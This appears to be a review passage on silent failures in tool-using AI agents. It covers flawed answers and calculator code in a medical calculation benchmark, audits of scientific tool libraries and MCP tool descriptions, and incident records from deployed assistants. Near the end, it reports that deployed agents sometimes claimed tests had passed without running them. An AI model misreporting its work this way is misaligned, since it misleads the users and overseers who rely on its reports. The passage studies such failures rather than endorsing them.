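These were leading models in January 2026, and all three companies have since released newer ones. The selection scores also depend on one expected set of calculators for each task, which GPT-5 drafted and people revised. A doctor might reasonably choose other calculators.

Later work has returned to large toolkits. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) uses embedding search and reranking to give the model 32 candidates, more than three times as many as AgentMD. Some of its calculators use another calculator's result as an input. A mistake in the first calculation can therefore affect the second, so the paper scores the intermediate results as well as the final answer.

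### When the benchmark's own answer is wrong

MedCalc-Bench's answers came from a process much like AgentMD's. GPT-4 extracted values from the notes, medical professionals checked them, and Python scripts calculated the results. Three groups have since found errors.

Wang and colleagues removed 108 faulty or outdated cases, about a tenth of the test set, after a clinician reviewed the doubtful ones. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and Python, to recompute each answer. It accepted a new answer only if at least four copies agreed or nearly agreed, and found that at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the note.

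The causes resemble the failures of an agent. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin. In another, the code for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one component twice. In a third, the question required a sodium correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. The right response is to decline to calculate, which would count as wrong on the original benchmark.

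Physicians then worked out 50 of the cases where the original and recomputed answers differed most. Their answers matched the recomputed ones 74% of the time and the original ones 20%. These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the cases were chosen for their disagreement. The recomputed answers are also far from perfect, since they didn't match the physicians' answers in about a quarter of these cases.

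When Ye and colleagues tested four leading models in February 2026, the models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. Some of that gain could come from the models making the same mistakes as Gemini. Wrong answers can also harm training. The researchers trained a small model on the recomputed answers, and it scored 51.9% on the physicians' 50 cases, compared with 38.4% for an identical model trained on the original answers.

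Krohn-Grimberghe checked the code instead of the individual answers and found more than 20 errors in the 55 calculators. One script, which scores a patient's other illnesses, misspelt a field name as `liver_diease`, so it gave every patient with liver disease zero points for it without raising an exception. The script for the 2021 CKD-EPI kidney equation used 0.7 instead of 0.9 as a constant for men. For the 70-year-old man in the earlier example, that would lower the result from 81 to about 60, which is borderline for chronic kidney disease. The calculators came from a published and widely used dataset, so such errors aren't limited to libraries that a model wrote.

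Checking only final answers can also hide a model's mistakes. When Wang and colleagues required the formula, the extracted values and the arithmetic all to be right, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Part of the drop comes from a stricter limit on rounding error. MedCalc-Bench accepts most numerical answers within 5% of the right one, while the new scoring allows an error of at most 0.005 in an answer with two decimal places.

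### What is still unknown about patients

None of these studies measured what happens to patients when doctors use such an agent. The test questions did not involve real patients waiting for treatment, and AgentMD processed hospital notes retrospectively.

Accuracy scores are a poor substitute, because errors of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. If a patient's true creatinine clearance is 48 mL/min, MedCalc-Bench would accept an answer of 50, but that difference can change the dose under the rivaroxaban rule mentioned earlier. In another patient, a much larger error might not change the dose.

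Jin and colleagues came closest to studying outcomes when they ran AgentMD on the admission notes of 9,822 hospital patients and compared its results with which of them died there. Of the 604 calculators they could test this way, 113 ranked patients by risk of death better than GPT-4 did without calculators. Most calculators in the analysis applied to fewer than 100 patients, so some of the 113 may have done better by chance. The rankings also used GPT-4's ratings of how severe, urgent and certain each risk was, not the calculators' scores directly. Even an accurate prediction of death doesn't show that a doctor who saw it could have prevented the death.

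It is also unclear how often doctors would notice a wrong result. Ahn cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. The survey wasn't about doctors, and it relied on self-reports.

Ahn recommends starting with silent trials, in which an agent runs alongside normal care but doctors don't see its results. These trials would show how often the agent fails on current patients with incomplete records. Researchers would then need to study it in everyday clinical work and compare care with and without it, measuring missed findings, workload and patients' health as well as correct answers.

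## Audits of tool libraries and records from deployed systems

Fault-injection experiments show how agents respond to broken tools, but not how tools break in ordinary use. To learn about that, researchers have examined tool libraries, public servers and records from deployed systems.

### The ToolUniverse audit

ToolUniverse is a library that connects AI agents to scientific databases and programs. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, published an audit of its silent failures in September 2026. The audit had five steps:

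1. The researchers randomly sampled 63 databases and other resources, which ToolUniverse reaches through more than 285 wrappers.
2. A coding agent read each resource's manuals, release notes and bug reports. It listed places where the website, the API and the wrapper seemed to disagree.
3. For each suspected fault, the researchers generated a request that should trigger it. The request asked for scientific information and didn't mention that anything might be missing.
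4. A second agent, running the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, carried out the request. If the fault appeared, the agent ran four more requests aimed at the same fault, and otherwise two more.
5. The coding agent judged the results. Two of the researchers then checked 198 test cases by hand, covering 15 resources and 104 wrappers.

Of the 91 confirmed silent failures, 52 came from the API layer and 25 from the wrapper. Most of the others came from the resource or from the agent misreading a result. The most common problem was missing data or fields, which occurred 38 times.

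The split between API and wrapper is approximate because the paper's labels are inconsistent. For example, it attributes a missing feature of KEGG, a database of biological pathways, to the wrapper, but also states that KEGG's API lacks the feature.

**An agent can present a capped list as complete.** The Electron Microscopy Data Bank has more than 61,000 entries on biological structures. Suppose a user asks for every entry that matches a broad term, but the search tool returns at most 1,000 records. The call succeeds, and the agent presents those records as the full set, so any total based on them will be too low. Jeffries found the same weakness in the archive search described earlier.

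**A correct score gets the wrong meaning.** ChIP-Atlas, a database of experiments on gene regulation, uses a program that scores regions of DNA by statistical significance:

score = −10 × log₁₀(q)

A smaller q means stronger evidence. The agent treated a score of 500 as an ordinary count, but it means that q is 10⁻⁵⁰. The values of q for scores of 500 and 250 differ by a factor of 10²⁵, but a reader who made the same mistake might think that the first score represents twice as much of something as the second. Some automatic checks search the tool output for the number, and they would find 500 and accept it.

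The agent's own search terms caused another failure. A user asked for clinical trials with "FDAAA 801 violations", which concern a US law on reporting trial results. The agent searched for the whole phrase when it should have entered only "FDAAA 801", so the database returned nothing. A user could easily take the empty result to mean there were no violations.

### Why 91 out of 198 is not a failure rate

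The researchers confirmed a failure in 46% of the cases they checked, but every case targeted a suspected fault, so the percentage measures how often their suspicions were right, not how often the tools fail. They also give conflicting accounts of how they chose the 15 resources. They say in one passage that they picked resources with documented candidate failures, and in another that they picked them at random.

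Using one small model also limits the results. A stronger model might have looked up the score's definition or tried a second search term, but it couldn't have recovered a field that the wrapper removed.

Some of the 91 failures are missing features rather than wrong results. For example, the ChIP-Atlas website can run an analysis that its API can't. A missing feature does little harm if the agent reports that it can't do the analysis. But an audit that starts from documentation will miss faults that the documentation gives no hint of. Singh and colleagues warn against treating their proportions as typical.

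### Tool definitions on public servers

A model can't inspect a tool's code, so it has to rely on the tool's definition. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared definitions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They had a language model judge each pair twice, once looking for agreement and once for disagreement, and then settle any conflict between its answers. It flagged 9.93% of the definitions as not matching the code. Most of the mismatches came from a small share of the servers.

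The most common mismatch was a definition that overstated what the tool could do. In one of the study's illustrations, a tool is described as searching local and cloud files but searches only local ones. If a file is in the cloud, the search won't find it, and the agent may report that it doesn't exist. Other tools had effects that their definitions left out, such as saving the user's query.

*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 servers and found that 3,449 (32%) gave a parameter the wrong meaning and 3,093 (29%) didn't describe what a tool returns. Without that description, an agent may have to guess a result's unit. Tool names were repeated on 73% of the servers. The records of 367,174 MCP tools show that tools with the same name can take different parameters.

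*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classifies 19 reported issues in which tools never reached the model in a usable form. Faulty registration on the server caused 16 of them. Better search doesn't help when the server fails to list a tool.

### What better definitions gain and cost

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate the descriptions of 856 tools on six qualities: purpose, guidance on use, limitations, parameters, completeness and examples. The models scored each quality from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a defect.

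By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect. The purpose was unclear in 56%, and 89.8% didn't adequately state the tool's limitations. Descriptions from official servers were not measurably better than those from community servers. PayPal's description of its `create_invoice` tool, for instance, was just "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

The 97.1% figure is based on a strict standard, since a description could fail merely for lacking a good example. In the same study, removing the examples from improved descriptions did not significantly change agents' success.

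Hasan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the descriptions of 202 tools, using records of real calls to add examples and limitations. Four models attempted 231 tasks with the new descriptions.

| Model | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Steps, original | Steps, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
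| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points, and the median number of steps rose by 67%. Success fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area, but three of those drops were only one task each. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 completed five fewer web-search tasks, and it used a different search service from the one in the original test.

The extra steps may not be inevitable either. Hasan and colleagues took the original scores for the first three models from an earlier study. They ran both versions themselves only with Qwen3-Next, which succeeded more often and took 26% fewer steps with the rewritten descriptions. Its rewritten descriptions were also shorter, because the full versions didn't fit its context window.

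Shorter text sometimes worked better for other models too. On 40 finance tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 57.5% with the full descriptions and 67.5% with only the purpose and guidance. The guidance for a share-price tool included advice to set the end date a day later than expected, because the tool returned the previous day's closing price. An agent without that advice could report the wrong day's price and see no error. The full description also included a confusing, machine-written statement about the tool's limitations.

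Very long tool descriptions can also cause failures. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) analysed 399 pieces of feedback on MCP and found developers complaining of this.

### Fixed tools for warehouse alarms

Clear definitions don't help when an agent writes faulty code around a tool. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon reduced this risk in an agent that diagnoses alarms at warehouse loading docks. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision steps, such as checking whether an error rate has crossed a threshold. It originally wrote new code for each step every time an alarm went off.

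The researchers replaced this code with one fixed tool per step. To build a tool, a model first worked through the step on live data and recorded what it did. Another model then wrote the tool from the recording and the written procedure. The system tested the tool on labelled cases and repaired it up to three times. With the recording and repairs, 94.5% of the tools passed every test in a separate set of cases, compared with 75.7% when the model had only the written procedure.

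They then replayed 1,500 historical alarms with known answers.

| Model running the agent | Errors with new code each time | Errors with fixed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Fixed tools therefore prevented about 14 or 15 errors per 1,500 alarms. The researchers trained the agents differently for the two conditions, but this probably doesn't explain the gain, because the Qwen agent trained to use tools did about as well with them switched off as the one trained without tools.

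Kujanpää and colleagues inspected cases where the two versions disagreed and found two recurring problems with the original. Its code sometimes used a similar but wrong metric, or combined figures that the procedure required it to check separately. At other times, the part of the agent that wrote the code reached the right conclusion but reported it incorrectly to the part that made the decision.

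These results come from a stable task in which each step has one known tool, so the agent never has to search a large library. The method also depends on a clear written procedure. In a separate test, clarifying the procedure and adding labelled cases raised the share of tools that passed from 94.5% to 99.9%.

**A fixed tool can also be wrong in the same way every time.** One data source silently switched from percentages to decimals, so 75 became 0.75. A tool that checks whether this rate exceeds 10% by comparing the number with 10 would return yes before the change and no after it, without raising an exception. A monitoring agent caught the change because the logged values had shifted. The agent also caught a tool that counted all past events when the procedure meant only current ones. That tool had passed its tests before deployment but returned yes suspiciously often in use.

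### Incidents with a known cause

The most detailed public record of silent failures comes from a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, traced the causes of 22 incidents over eight weeks. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks. A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures.

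In one incident, a server rejected a request and returned an error page with HTTP status 400. A logging bug saved the error text in a cache meant for data, so the failure was no longer flagged as an error when a language model read the cache. The model wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models), and the assistant sent this invented story to the user as a routine summary.

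In another incident, a program looked for a settings file in three places, all of them wrong, then switched to an unfiltered mode and ran that way for five days. It logged the change, but nobody read the message. The unit tests had passed because they were written with the same wrong locations.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports a similar problem in software for testing agents. A model rejected a setting with an HTTP 400 error, which the software discarded. Every task failed after a single model call, yet the run finished with a plausible log. The paper recommends requiring a minimum number of model calls per task, which would have exposed the problem.

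Faulty software around the model caused all three of these incidents. None of Wu's five categories covers choosing the wrong tool, and the closest case among these deployed systems is the warehouse code that used the wrong metric. But Wu studied only one system and classified its failures with an AI model's help, without independent reviewers.

Min and colleagues drew the tests described earlier from a much larger set of records, covering 252,557 sessions with deployed agents. These records do include poor choices by models, such as repeating failed calls unchanged or claiming that tests had passed without running them. On the deliberately selected cases, the nine models passed 67.9% of the tests that required a well-formed tool call, but only 8.1% of those that required a check before proceeding.

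### What field records miss

Wu's collection contains only failures that somebody noticed and explained, as the paper acknowledges. It also doesn't give the number of jobs that ran correctly, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the 22 incidents.

Searching logs automatically doesn't solve the problem, because Min and colleagues' method needs a visible sign of failure, such as an error message or a suspicious sequence of calls. The doctor's agent leaves no such sign when it enters pounds as kilograms. A doctor might question a clearance of 154 mL/min, but a wrong result within the usual range may never enter any record. Field records therefore probably overstate the share of failures that look strange.

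The warehouse test avoids this bias because the researchers had a correct answer for every alarm, whether or not anyone had noticed a problem. A hospital could similarly have someone redo a random sample of past calculations from the original patient records. If all 300 calculations in a sample were correct, the hospital could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%.
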